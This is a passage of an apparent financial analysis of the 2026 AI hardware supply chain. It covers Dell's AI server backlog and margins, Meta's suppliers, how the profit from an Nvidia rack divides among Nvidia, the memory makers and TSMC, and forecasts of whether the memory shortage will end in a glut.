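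94.1 + 60.2 − 22.0 = $132.3 billion

The backlog equals six quarters of deliveries at the current pace. A year earlier it was $18.4 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Dell Technologies ups AI server shipment outlook amid strong Q3* (2025).

Customers will have to wait for most of these new systems. CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026) shows that Dell raised its AI server revenue forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 by only $4 billion, to $78 billion, despite the $60.2 billion in orders. Vice chairman Jeff Clarke expects the gap between demand and supply to be wider in 2027 than in 2026, according to 杨's *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元* (2026).

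The value of Dell's backlog depends on whether its customers can follow through on their orders. In late 2025, Clarke described the potential buyers as a mix of specialist AI clouds, governments and ordinary companies. Some of the specialist clouds have less money than a hyperscaler, and several were late delivering capacity in 2026. Dell says it checks each order for the customer's quality and access to capital, land and power. These checks make cancellations less likely, but a customer that passes them can still lose its financing a year later.

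Dell reports a single operating profit for AI servers, ordinary servers and storage. It was $7.1 billion in the third quarter, or 17% of revenue, up from 12.4% a year earlier, according to *Dell Revenue More Than Doubles to $54.9 Billion* (Faisal, 2026). AI servers almost certainly have a much lower margin than that. If their margin was 6%, which is typical of this kind of assembly work, they made about $1.3 billion on $22.0 billion of sales. The other products would have made $5.8 billion on about $20 billion, a margin of 29%.

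On that assumption, AI servers brought in more than half of the division's revenue but less than a fifth of its profit. Dell's revenue from ordinary servers and networking equipment rose 235% to $15.0 billion. Clarke attributed the growth to replacements of old equipment, stricter security requirements, and demand for CPU servers to run AI agents. These CPU servers sell for about twice as much as a traditional company server.

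Higher memory prices probably explain much of the growth too. Suppose a server cost $10,000 in the summer of 2025, including $3,000 for memory. If memory became five times as expensive and the rest of the price stayed the same, the server would cost $22,000. Dell's revenue would more than double even if it sold the same number of servers.

### What happens when memory gets dearer

Rising component prices are dangerous for a company with thin margins. Suppose Dell agrees to deliver an AI rack for $4 million. Its parts and labor cost $3.76 million, including $800,000 for memory, which leaves a profit of $240,000, or 6%. If memory prices rise 30% before Dell buys the chips, the extra cost is:

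0.30 × $800,000 = $240,000

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose about 60% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so a server maker that had promised fixed prices for delivery months later could have lost its entire profit on those orders.

A server maker can limit its quotes to a few days, write contracts that let it pass on higher costs, or buy memory in advance. Dell's inventories rose to $29.4 billion from $10.4 billion a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026). Inventories nearly tripled while revenue doubled, which is consistent with buying memory in advance, although more expensive parts and half-finished racks would also raise the total.

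Dell's wider margin is good evidence that it passed the increases on to buyers of servers and storage. It had less success with PCs. 凤凰网's *戴尔Q3营收549亿美元同比增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元* (2026) reported that revenue in that division rose 3%, but operating profit fell 6% and sales to consumers dropped 15%. Households can put off buying a laptop more easily than a company with a half-built data center can put off buying servers.

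The business also ties up a lot of money, because Dell often has to pay for parts before its customers pay for racks. Dell's operations brought in $4.5 billion of cash in the quarter. The company returned $4.9 billion to shareholders and ended October owing about $0.5 billion more than it owned. This position is comfortable while orders are growing, but Dell has less protection than the memory makers if large customers pay late.

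### Who builds Meta's servers

Meta designs most of its own servers and hires contract manufacturers to build them. The company, then called Facebook, helped found the Open Compute Project in 2011, and Quanta of Taiwan built some of the first machines to Meta's designs. Meta has also long been one of the largest customers of Wiwynn, another Taiwanese manufacturer. Dell's main advantages are its sales force, standard designs and support staff, and Meta has little need to pay for any of them.

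The first Helios racks support this view. Su said in November that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro would begin shipping Helios systems in the fourth quarter. Meta already had racks online by then, so they must have come from another manufacturer.

The AMD agreement lets Meta buy accelerators directly or through authorized third parties, and both kinds of purchase count toward the warrant. AMD may therefore bill a contract server manufacturer for some of Meta's chips, which would make Meta's share of AMD's sales even harder for outsiders to determine.

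Some of Meta's money can still reach Dell indirectly. CoreWeave buys racks from Dell and other suppliers and rents capacity to Meta. In a similar arrangement in November 2025, IREN, a specialist cloud company, agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of accelerators and other equipment from Dell to supply computing to Microsoft. Dell doesn't name customers in its results, so outsiders can't tell how much of its $132.3 billion backlog will serve Meta.

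Contract manufacturers are more directly exposed to hyperscalers' spending than Dell is, but they don't depend on Meta alone. Quanta builds servers for several large cloud companies, and Wiwynn works for Microsoft and Amazon as well as Meta. Like Dell, they earn thin margins on expensive parts.

Meta spreads its accelerator orders as well. Santosh Janardhan, its head of infrastructure, said construction on this scale required several chip suppliers at once, according to Jon Peddie Research. A week before the AMD deal, Meta had agreed to buy millions of accelerators from Nvidia over several years. By the estimate above, AMD's first gigawatt is about 360,000 accelerators. Meta was also discussing the use of Google's TPUs, and it develops its own accelerator, MTIA, with Broadcom. AMD is therefore one of at least four possible sources, and Meta can shift the five optional gigawatts to any of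 the others.

### How the picks turned out

Judged by revenue from Meta, AMD so far only narrowly qualifies as a winner. It has a binding order worth $10 billion or more and has started to deliver it, but most of the money will come after 2026. Dell's sales grew even faster than AMD's over the year. It gained from AI spending in general, as expected, but there is very little evidence that it gained from Meta's spending in particular.

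AMD's share price depends heavily on the starting date:

| Date in 2026 | AMD share price | |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | about $250 | Meta gives its guidance |
| February 23 | $196.60 | last close before the Meta agreement |
| October 29 | about $566 | |
| November 2 | $466.84 | last close before third-quarter results day |
| November 24 | about $454 | |

The October 29 price is calculated from the next day's close and percentage fall, as reported in EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The last price is calculated by dividing Scott's (2026) $72.6 billion valuation of Meta's 160 million shares, in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*, by the number of shares.

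AMD shares lost about a fifth of their value in the less than four weeks after Meta issued its guidance, mainly because they fell 17% in one day after AMD reported its own results in early February. By November 24, they were about 80% above their price on the day of Meta's guidance and 131% above their price on February 23.

These gains are large, but AMD was a better choice than a fund that tracks a chip index, such as the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, only if the index rose less than 80% from late January. That assumption is less safe for 2026 than for most years, because memory prices rose several times over and such indexes include Micron and the toolmakers.

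Little of AMD's rise can have come from the Meta agreement. The shares rose about 9% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Fortune, and as much as 15%, according to Capital Brief. From a price of $196.60, that is $18–29 a share, or 7–11% of the $257 that the shares gained by November 24. Investors may have valued the agreement more highly after AMD showed it could ship Helios racks, but by then they also knew about new orders from other customers, booming CPU sales and AMD's forecast for 2027.

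The falls are also hard to connect to Meta. AMD's shares lost almost 18% over the two trading days of October 30 and November 2, although Meta had just raised the low end of its capex guidance. The day before the November 24 price, fears of new US tariffs had pushed down AI shares in general. Dell's share price would be an even worse guide to Meta's influence, because any rise would mostly reflect a backlog from customers that Dell does not name.

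## How much money each stage of the supply chain keeps

Of every $100 that a cloud company spends on Nvidia's newest AI rack, Nvidia keeps nearly $40 as operating profit and the memory makers keep about $20. TSMC and the company that assembles the rack keep only a few dollars between them. Across all their products, the three large memory makers now earn more than twice as much as Nvidia, and they are paying much of that to shareholders.

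### What $100 buys

On June 8, 2026, Bernstein analysts led by Stacy Rasgon estimated that a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack costs its buyer about $9.1 million, according to Wallstreetcn. The rack contains 72 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators and 36 of its Vera CPUs.

Bernstein listed HBM separately from the accelerators, at $1.09 million. The table leaves out that line to avoid counting the money twice, because HBM is part of the accelerator. Nvidia buys the HBM, TSMC attaches it, and the customer pays for the finished unit. Bernstein also used the price it expects in 2027, $53 per gigabyte, compared with about $16.60 in June.

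| Part of the rack | Cost | Out of every $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, including HBM | $3.96 million | $49 |
| Storage drives | $1.28 million | $16 |
| Networking | $1.27 million | $16 |
| Memory for the CPUs | $0.80 million | $10 |
| CPUs | $0.18 million | $2 |
| Cooling | $0.16 million | $2 |
| Power supplies | $0.15 million | $2 |
| Everything else, including assembly | about $0.21 million | $3 |
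| Total | about $8.0 million | $100 |

The total is close to Morgan Stanley's earlier estimate of $7.8 million. That figure is what cloud companies pay, not what the rack costs Nvidia, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*.

Reports disagree about whether the $2.0 million that Morgan Stanley allowed for memory includes HBM. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, assumed that it does. *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, from Tom's Hardware, took it to mean the CPUs' memory and the flash storage, and counted HBM with the accelerators. Bernstein's figures for CPU memory and flash storage add up to $2.08 million, so Tom's Hardware is probably right.

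Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity requires about $32 billion for racks and $15 billion for land, buildings, and electrical and cooling systems. Racks therefore make up about two thirds of the total, the same share that Microsoft and Alphabet spend on equipment.

### What Nvidia pays its suppliers

A Rubin accelerator sells for about $55,000 and costs Nvidia $9,247 to make, according to a UBS estimate reported in 中华网's *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容 内存总量飙升至340.4TB 造价或高达4160万美元* (2026). HBM accounts for $4,943 of that cost, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher*. The $49 for accelerators therefore divides roughly like this:

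- $4.40 pays for HBM.
- $3.90 pays for processor chips, packaging and other parts.
- $41 stays with Nvidia, which still has to pay for research, sales and other overheads.

UBS's figures do not separate wafers from packaging, but a cost breakdown of Nvidia's previous-generation chip, the B200, suggests the split. *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put the B200's processor chips at $900 and its packaging at $1,100. Units that failed during packaging added about $1,000. If Rubin's costs apart from HBM divide in the same way, about $1 of the original $100 would pay for processor wafers and slightly more than $1 for packaging. TSMC does most of this work, so it would receive only $2 or $3 for the part of the rack that does the computing.

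Memory was already the largest component cost of AI accelerators before prices rose in 2026. Epoch AI found that HBM's share of component spending on accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Total component spending on these chips grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

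Memory for the CPUs now costs more than memory for the accelerators. UBS estimated that a Vera CPU costs $20,059 with its memory and $704 without it. By that estimate, the ordinary DRAM in a whole rack costs about $700,000, almost twice the $356,000 that Nvidia spends on HBM. Digital Citizen put memory at 62% of the cost of a unit with two accelerators and one CPU, but that figure seems to leave out one accelerator's HBM. Including it raises the share to about 75%.

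HBM was in fact a rather poor use of a wafer in mid-2026. Nvidia paid about $17 per gigabyte for HBM and $12.60 for the CPUs' memory, but a gigabyte of HBM takes up two to three times as much wafer. To bring in the same revenue per wafer, HBM would have to cost:

2 × $12.60 = $25, to 3 × $12.60 = $38 per gigabyte

TrendForce's forecast for 2027 works out to $24–44, so the expected increase would only bring HBM roughly level with ordinary memory. On its September call, Micron said higher prices for 2027 had already narrowed the gap between its HBM and ordinary DRAM margins.

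Nvidia can pass these increases on, and Zafar reported in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein expects it to. At $53 per gigabyte, HBM would make up about 13% of spending on the rack instead of 4%. Nvidia can also buy less memory. According to a GF Securities analysis reported by TrendForce (2026), Nvidia may fit the CPUs with smaller memory modules because memory would otherwise make up about 29% of its parts bill, above the preferred 20%. Halving the CPU memory would save Nvidia about $350,000 per rack at UBS's prices.

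### Who keeps the profit from a rack

The operating profits at each stage can be added together because operating profit is what a company has left after paying its suppliers and its own running costs. Adding up the companies' revenue from a rack would count some money several times. For example, the $4.40 for HBM appears in a memory maker's sales, then in Nvidia's, and often in a server assembler's.

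Nvidia receives at least $57 of the $100: $49 for accelerators, $2 for CPUs and about $6 for its network switches. At its company-wide operating margin of 67%, it keeps:

0.67 × $57 = $38

The memory makers receive about $4 for HBM, $9 for CPU memory and up to $16 for drives. At margins of 72% or more, they would keep at least $21 of that $29, but some of the drive money goes to other companies, so $20 is a reasonable estimate. TSMC keeps between $1 and $2. An assembler with a 3% margin would keep $3 if it bought and resold every part, and less if the cloud company supplied some.

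These amounts are approximate because company-wide margins cover many products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* puts Vera Rubin at only about 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue for August to October. Nvidia's share of the profit may shrink as Vera Rubin replaces older racks. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72% in the following quarter.

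### Nvidia's share of hyperscaler spending

Nvidia's sales to hyperscale customers were $60.1 billion from August to October. The four hyperscalers' capex from July to September was about $210 billion:

60.1 ÷ 210 = 29%

The true share is probably a little lower, because Nvidia may count other large cloud companies as hyperscale customers. Equipment is about two thirds of capex, and Nvidia's share of equipment spending alone would be about 43%. That is less than the $57 it receives from every $100 spent on its own racks, because the hyperscalers also buy ordinary servers, AMD accelerators and chips of their own design.

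Nvidia's hyperscale sales grew about 71% in a year, while the four companies' capex grew 84%, so Nvidia's share of their capex fell from about 31% to 29%. The change is small, and the sales and capex periods are a month apart, but it fits with memory taking up a larger part of the same budgets. Nvidia's sales to specialist AI clouds, industry and other companies grew faster, nearly tripling to $47.5 billion.

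### Operating margins

Operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue. The table compares each company's latest quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

| Company | Quarter in 2026 | Year earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | June–August | 32% | about 82% |
| SK Hynix | July–September | 47% | 80% |
| Samsung, chips only | July–September | 21% | 72% |
| Nvidia | August–October | 63% | 67% |
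| TSMC | April–June | 50% | about 60% |
| AMD | July–September | 14% | about 20% |
| Dell | August–October | 8% | 14% |
| Foxconn | July–September | 3% | about 3% |

The latest figures for Micron, TSMC, AMD and Foxconn are estimates. *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Micron's net income was $37.7 billion on revenue of $54.2 billion. Adding back tax at about 15% gives an operating profit of roughly $44 billion. The TSMC estimate is based on the 68% gross margin that Wei mentioned in July, less overheads of about 8% of revenue. The AMD estimate is based on a gross margin of 55%, less overheads of about 35%, and excludes the cost of the share warrants. The Foxconn estimate is based on the assumption that its margin is still near 3%, as it has been for years.

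Samsung's 72% margin, reported by Baburajan (2026) in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*, covers both its foundry and memory businesses. The foundry is much less profitable, so the margin on memory alone must be higher.

Nvidia and TSMC had higher margins than any of the three memory makers in the summer of 2025. SK Hynix's margin was 58% at the end of that year, still below Nvidia's, but it reached 76% in the second quarter of 2026, when Nvidia's was 66%. By autumn all three memory makers were ahead.

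The change in total profit was even larger. In the third quarter, Samsung's chip division made $80 billion, SK Hynix $63 billion and Micron, in its slightly earlier quarter, about $44 billion. Their combined $187 billion was 2.4 times Nvidia's operating profit of $77.5 billion. A year earlier, the three had made about $17 billion, less than half of Nvidia's $36 billion.

Nvidia keeps more money from each of its racks than the memory makers do, but the memory makers can earn more overall because they also sell memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Buyers of those products pay the higher memory prices too, and none of that money passes through Nvidia.

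### Why the margins differ

The memory makers gained almost entirely because memory was scarce. Their products follow common standards, so a customer can usually replace one maker's modules with another's after testing them, which keeps prices down in a normal market. In 2026 none of the three makers had memory to spare, so customers gained little from being able to switch.

Nvidia's margin depends much less on a shortage than memory makers' margins do. Its customers have built their software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving that software to another accelerator takes time and skilled engineers. AMD is the only other company that sells comparable accelerators widely, although Google and Amazon have their own. Nvidia's margin rose only four percentage points in a year when memory makers' margins rose by 33 to 51 points.

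TSMC's customers would have the hardest time switching suppliers, because they would have to redesign their chips. By that measure, TSMC could charge more than any other supplier, but it has chosen not to. Its wafers were also less scarce than memory at first. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor chips. TSMC could therefore give AI customers more wafers by making fewer for phones and PCs, whereas HBM makers had almost no other customers to take supply from.

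AMD sells in the same undersupplied market as Nvidia and buys from the same suppliers, but its operating margin is less than a third of Nvidia's. Its gross margin is about 20 points lower, partly because it has to offer better terms to win customers. Overheads explain more of the gap. Nvidia's were $9.2 billion, or 8% of its revenue. AMD also has to develop accelerators, CPUs and software, but has about a ninth of Nvidia's revenue to pay for them.

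Server makers have many rivals, and a hyperscaler that owns the design can move production to another factory fairly easily. Their margins also look low because most of their revenue goes to suppliers. Suppose an assembler buys $95 of parts, spends $2 on labor and other costs, and sells the rack for $100. Its margin is only 3%, but it earned $3 after spending only $2 on its own work. If parts get more expensive and it still earns $3, its margin falls even though it is no worse off. Dell's margin rose despite more expensive parts, helped by its ordinary servers and storage.

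### What the memory makers did with the money

SK Hynix and Samsung both plan to return more money to shareholders for 2026 than they invest in buildings and machines. The table converts won at the late October exchange rate.

| | Capex for 2026 | Payouts to shareholders | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | at least 45 trillion won ($34 billion) | about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) | 114.5 trillion won ($86 billion) at the end of September |
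| Samsung | 84.4 trillion won ($64 billion) | 90–110 trillion won ($68–83 billion) | over 100 trillion won at the end of 2025 |
| Micron (fiscal year) | over $25 billion | all excess cash "over time" | $33.2 billion left after capex in June–August alone |

SK Hynix's plan consists mainly of at least 30 trillion won ($23 billion) in dividends and more than 60 trillion won ($45 billion) in share buybacks, according to Nam. The company cancels the shares it buys back, so each remaining share represents a larger part of the company. Half of its third-quarter dividend of 14 trillion won ($11 billion) was a special payment from gains on its investment in Kioxia.

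The buybacks include a 40 trillion won program that SK Hynix had completed by October. The company raised about the same amount by selling new shares on the Nasdaq in July, so together the two transactions brought in almost no money for fabs.

By late October, Samsung had made or planned only 35 trillion won ($26 billion) of its payouts, including a quarterly dividend of 30 trillion won, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung’s Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (2026). The board will decide in late January 2027 how to pay the other 55–75 trillion won ($41–57 billion).

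Micron has promised to return 100% of its excess cash over time, mainly through buybacks. It will start increasing them on December 9, 2026, two years after it signed its final subsidy agreement under the US CHIPS Act. The promise doesn't fix an amount, because Micron decides how much cash it needs to keep, and some of its cash is customer deposits that it may have to give back. The sums could still be very large, since Micron's operations brought in $44 billion from June to August. Two more quarters like that would leave $63 billion after the $25 billion of capex planned for the first half of fiscal 2027.

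### Restraint or too little investment

The payouts probably reduced the world's memory supply very little in 2026 and 2027. SK Hynix and Samsung could not have used the money to finish a new fab in that time, and ASML has no spare EUV machines to sell them. SK Hynix also still had far more cash than debt at the end of September, so it didn't have to choose between paying a dividend and buying machines.

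Memory makers also have good reasons not to build fabs just because they have a windfall. Most of the money came from prices that could fall quickly, whereas a fab costs money for decades. If they build less, shareholders can invest the cash in other businesses, and the makers will have fewer underused fabs to pay for if memory prices collapse.

The case for more investment rests on the makers' own forecasts. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. If it builds another fab as quickly as M15X, starting in late 2026 on land it already has, that fab could reach full output by the middle of 2029, in time to sell into the shortage. The payouts for 2026 would cover the 26.6 trillion won still needed for the first Yongin building almost four times:

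100 ÷ 26.6 = 3.8

Under its usual staged approach, SK Hynix could order the much more expensive machines later.

Uncertain demand is also a weaker excuse than it used to be. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The $111 billion increase, though not all for memory, is about as much as the three memory makers' chip budgets for all of 2026.

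The makers' restraint is therefore easier to defend for equipment than for buildings. They could hardly have installed much more equipment in 2026, but they could have started more fab shells, at least where they had land and electricity. Shareholders would have paid for any shells that stayed empty, while customers will bear the cost if there are too few, because they have no other large supplier.

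## Whether the expansion will end in a glut

Memory makers fear empty fabs because their past booms ended in gluts, when the industry could make far more memory than customers would buy at a profitable price. The makers expect the current shortage to last for years. Most independent forecasters expect it to ease sooner, and TrendForce expects a surplus of NAND as early as 2027. DRAM prices will probably fall in 2028. But prices are now so far above costs that losses like those of 2023 would probably also require a sharp slowdown in AI spending.

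### How a shortage turns into a surplus

Memory makers order fabs while prices are high, and prices collapse if demand has slowed by the time the fabs open. A simple model shows how much this delay matters. Suppose customers want 100 units of memory in year 0 and 25% more each year, and makers can supply only 90% of that until new fabs open. Each year the makers order enough capacity to meet all the demand they expect three years later, assuming growth stays at 25%. The model compares a case where growth does stay at 25% with one where it halves to 12.5% in year 3 and stays there.

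| Year | Capacity | Demand, steady growth | Shortage or surplus | Demand, growth halves | Shortage or surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100 | 10% short | 100 | 10% short |
| 1 | 113 | 125 | 10% short | 125 | 10% short |
| 2 | 141 | 156 | 10% short | 156 | 10% short |
| 3 | 195 | 195 | balanced | 176 | 11% surplus |
| 4 | 244 | 244 | balanced | 198 | 23% surplus |
| 5 | 305 | 305 | balanced | 223 | 37% surplus |

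If demand grows steadily, the shortage ends in year 3 and the market stays in balance. If growth slows in year 3, the surplus reaches 37% of demand, even though demand rises every year, because the makers have already ordered the capacity for years 4 and 5. Even if they ordered nothing more, demand would not catch up until year 8.

Building in stages shortens the surplus. If makers start buildings three years ahead but order machines only one year ahead, they could decide in year 3 not to buy the machines for year 4. Capacity would then stay at 195, and demand would overtake it within a year. If machines took two years to arrive, capacity would still rise to 244, and demand would catch up in year 6.

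Chipmaking machines now take one to two years to arrive, according to C.J. Muse, a Cantor analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026). Muse expects the wait to limit new supply. But the wait also forces chipmakers to commit to expansion earlier, which makes a surplus harder to avoid if demand slows.

The model also treats all makers as one company. If three rivals each built enough for 40% of the market, together they would have 20% too much capacity even with steady demand.

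### The slumps of 2018–19 and 2022–23

The last two slumps began differently, but DRAM prices fell by about two thirds in both. The prices in the table are for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, the standard PC memory chip of the time.

| | 2018–19 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price | $8.19 in September 2018, $2.81 in December 2019 | $4.10 in September 2021, $1.30 in September 2023 |
| SK Hynix operating result | profit of 20.8 trillion won ($19 billion) in 2018, 2.7 trillion ($2 billion) in 2019 | profit of 12.4 trillion won ($11 billion) in 2021, loss of 7.7 trillion ($6 billion) in 2023 |
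| SK Hynix capex | about 17 trillion won ($15 billion) in 2018, 12.7 trillion ($11 billion) in 2019 | 19.0 trillion won ($15 billion) in 2022, 8.3 trillion ($6 billion) in 2023 |

Cloud companies helped cause the first slump by buying heavily in 2017 and 2018, then cutting their orders while they used up their stock. The industry still shipped more bits of DRAM in 2019 than in 2018, but supply had grown faster. SK Hynix's profit reached a record in the third quarter of 2018 and was 79% lower two quarters later. Record results in late 2026 are therefore poor evidence that a downturn is far away.

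The second slump followed the pandemic boom in PCs and phones. SK Hynix and Micron cut production and investment. Samsung waited until April 2023 to announce a production cut. It kept its chip capital spending at about 48 trillion won ($37 billion) that year, even though its chip division lost 14.9 trillion won ($11 billion). A maker with enough cash can prolong a slump this way, and all three now have far more cash than they did then.

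### The makers' case for a long shortage

All three memory makers expect the shortage to last for years, and SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030. But they benefit if customers believe them, because those customers have a reason to sign longer contracts at higher prices. TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028* reported that Dell's chief executive also thinks the shortage could last until 2030. Dell buys memory, but it also benefits if worried customers order servers early.

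The fab schedules make a shortage in 2027 likely. DRAM demand also still looked strong at the end of 2026. Samsung forecast that its DRAM shipments would rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网, and SK Hynix forecast about 25%. If contract prices rise another 10–15% in the same quarter, as TrendForce predicts, customers will have bought much more DRAM even at higher prices.

The forecasts for 2029 and 2030 depend much more on demand. On SK Hynix's October call, 董 reported, the company cited predictions that approved power capacity for cloud companies would more than double in 2027 and that the market for AI data center infrastructure would grow about 40% a year until 2030. Four years of 40% growth would make that market 3.8 times as large. If the four hyperscalers' capex grew equally fast from about $730 billion in 2026, it would reach:

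730 × 1.4⁴ = about $2,800 billion in 2030

That is almost five times the roughly $580 billion in cash their operations generated in 2025. SK Hynix expects more companies and governments to build AI data centers too, which would spread the cost, but customers would still have to find a lot of new money for spending to reach the forecast.

Micron expects cars and robots to become major buyers by the end of the decade. A highly automated car typically has more than 200 gigabytes of DRAM, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of Micron's September call. A million such cars would need about 200,000 terabytes, roughly the amount in 2,600 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia expected to sell nearly that many racks in one quarter of 2026. Cars and robots will add to demand, but they could not replace data centers if AI spending fell.

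### What independent forecasters expect

Goldman Sachs estimates that DRAM supply will fall 5.1% short of demand in 2027 and only 1.2% short in 2028, according to *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (김, 2026). Morgan Stanley warned the same month that fabs opening from late 2027 could reduce makers' profitability from 2028. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and thinks the market could shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives the dates from TrendForce's November forecast.

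| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | October | shortage until 2030 |
| Samsung | October | tight supply through 2028 |
| Micron | September | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026, no end in sight |
| Sigmaintell | September | smaller gap in 2027, possible pullback in 2029 |
| Morgan Stanley | November | lower profitability possible from 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | November | DRAM prices up 32% in 2027, down 19% in 2028 |
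| TrendForce | November | DRAM prices fall from early 2028, or late 2027 in a weak market |

Goldman expects prices to fall in 2028, even though it still forecasts a slight shortage that year rather than a glut. The bank had previously predicted a fall of only 5%. *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026) reports that it now expects more supply, mainly from China, and weaker demand from phone and PC makers. But it also thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM in 15 years.

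Even after a 19% fall, DRAM would be very expensive. If the price in the summer of 2025 was 100, TrendForce's quarterly increases put the average for 2026 at about 472. Goldman's forecasts then give an average for 2028 of:

472 × 1.32 × 0.81 = 505

Large buyers would still be paying about five times the 2025 price. This helps explain why Samsung would still have an operating margin of 35% in 2028 in Goldman's severe downturn scenario, where prices fall as much as in recent slumps. Its operating profit would be 54% below Goldman's main forecast.

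TrendForce has also become less optimistic, cutting its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1,153 billion, up 69% from 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Most of that growth has already happened. The forecast implies 2026 revenue of about $682 billion, including $444 billion in the first three quarters and $238 billion in the fourth. Four quarters at the fourth-quarter level would total about $950 billion, so 2027 revenue would be only 21% above the pace at the end of 2026.

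The forecasts differ most on NAND. TrendForce expects contract prices to be flat or fall up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and then to keep falling, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). Goldman expects average prices to rise 20% in 2027 before falling 21% in 2028, and Micron expects tight supply in both years. NAND contract prices in early 2027 will be the first real test of the makers' forecasts. They will be a weaker guide to DRAM prices, because makers can increase NAND output by converting existing lines.

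TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) gives some support to the makers' view that this cycle is different. It forecasts that long-term contracts will reduce volatility and that margins will settle above their old average. It also forecasts that the three large makers will generate $1.3 trillion in free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, including about $300 billion in 2026. The rest averages about $500 billion a year for 2027 and 2028, enough to pay for far more fabs than the makers have announced.

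Investors already seem to expect a slump. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that fears of oversupply had stalled a rally in memory shares. By late October SK Hynix traded at 3.1 times its forecast 2027 earnings, a price that makes sense only if investors expect those earnings to be short-lived. Goldman estimates from the two Korean makers' November share prices that investors assumed no growth in cloud capex in 2028 and memory prices 40% below Goldman's earlier forecast.

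### A few buyers and a lot of borrowing

A few cloud companies account for most of the growth in memory demand, and they are borrowing more to pay for it. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. The Bank also counts Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, so its figures don't match the totals for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

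The Bank put the six companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. This figure includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It is not an estimate of losses. Some of the commitments it covers are orders that give suppliers the confidence to build. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Trouble at one company could therefore reduce orders at several others.

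The usual reply is that the largest hyperscalers are very profitable and could pay for most of their data centers without borrowing. That was true of their budgets in 2026, but it will be harder in 2027. Suppose the cash from their operations grows 20% a year from $580 billion in 2025, and their capex grows 60% in 2027, the rate SK Hynix expects for cloud companies worldwide:

580 × 1.2 × 1.2 = $835 billion of cash

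730 × 1.6 = $1,170 billion of capex

The four companies would have to raise another $335 billion, even if they paid no dividends and bought back no shares. If lenders refused, the companies could still spend more than in 2026, but their capex would grow 14% instead of 60%. The makers would then face a slowdown at least as sharp as the one in the model.

Smaller AI cloud companies depend more on outside money, and memory buyers are already worried about them. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reported that companies in the supply chain began reviewing their 2027 and 2028 plans early in the fourth quarter. They feared that US policy could slow data center construction and that Nvidia might change how it finances specialist clouds. They also cited international tensions affecting sales of advanced chips and rented computing. TrendForce found that DRAM buying had slowed only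 slightly as a result.

Raising money has also become harder for at least one memory company. Solidigm, SK Hynix's storage drive subsidiary, dropped its plan to go public, and SK Hynix blamed volatile markets and falling chip stocks.

### Orders that exceed real needs

Duplicate orders make demand look stronger than it is, and so does stockpiling. Suppose memory buyers normally hold four weeks' supply and decide to double that over a year. They have to buy about 8% more than they use. If they go back to four weeks the following year, they buy about 8% less than they use:

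92.3 ÷ 107.7 = 0.86

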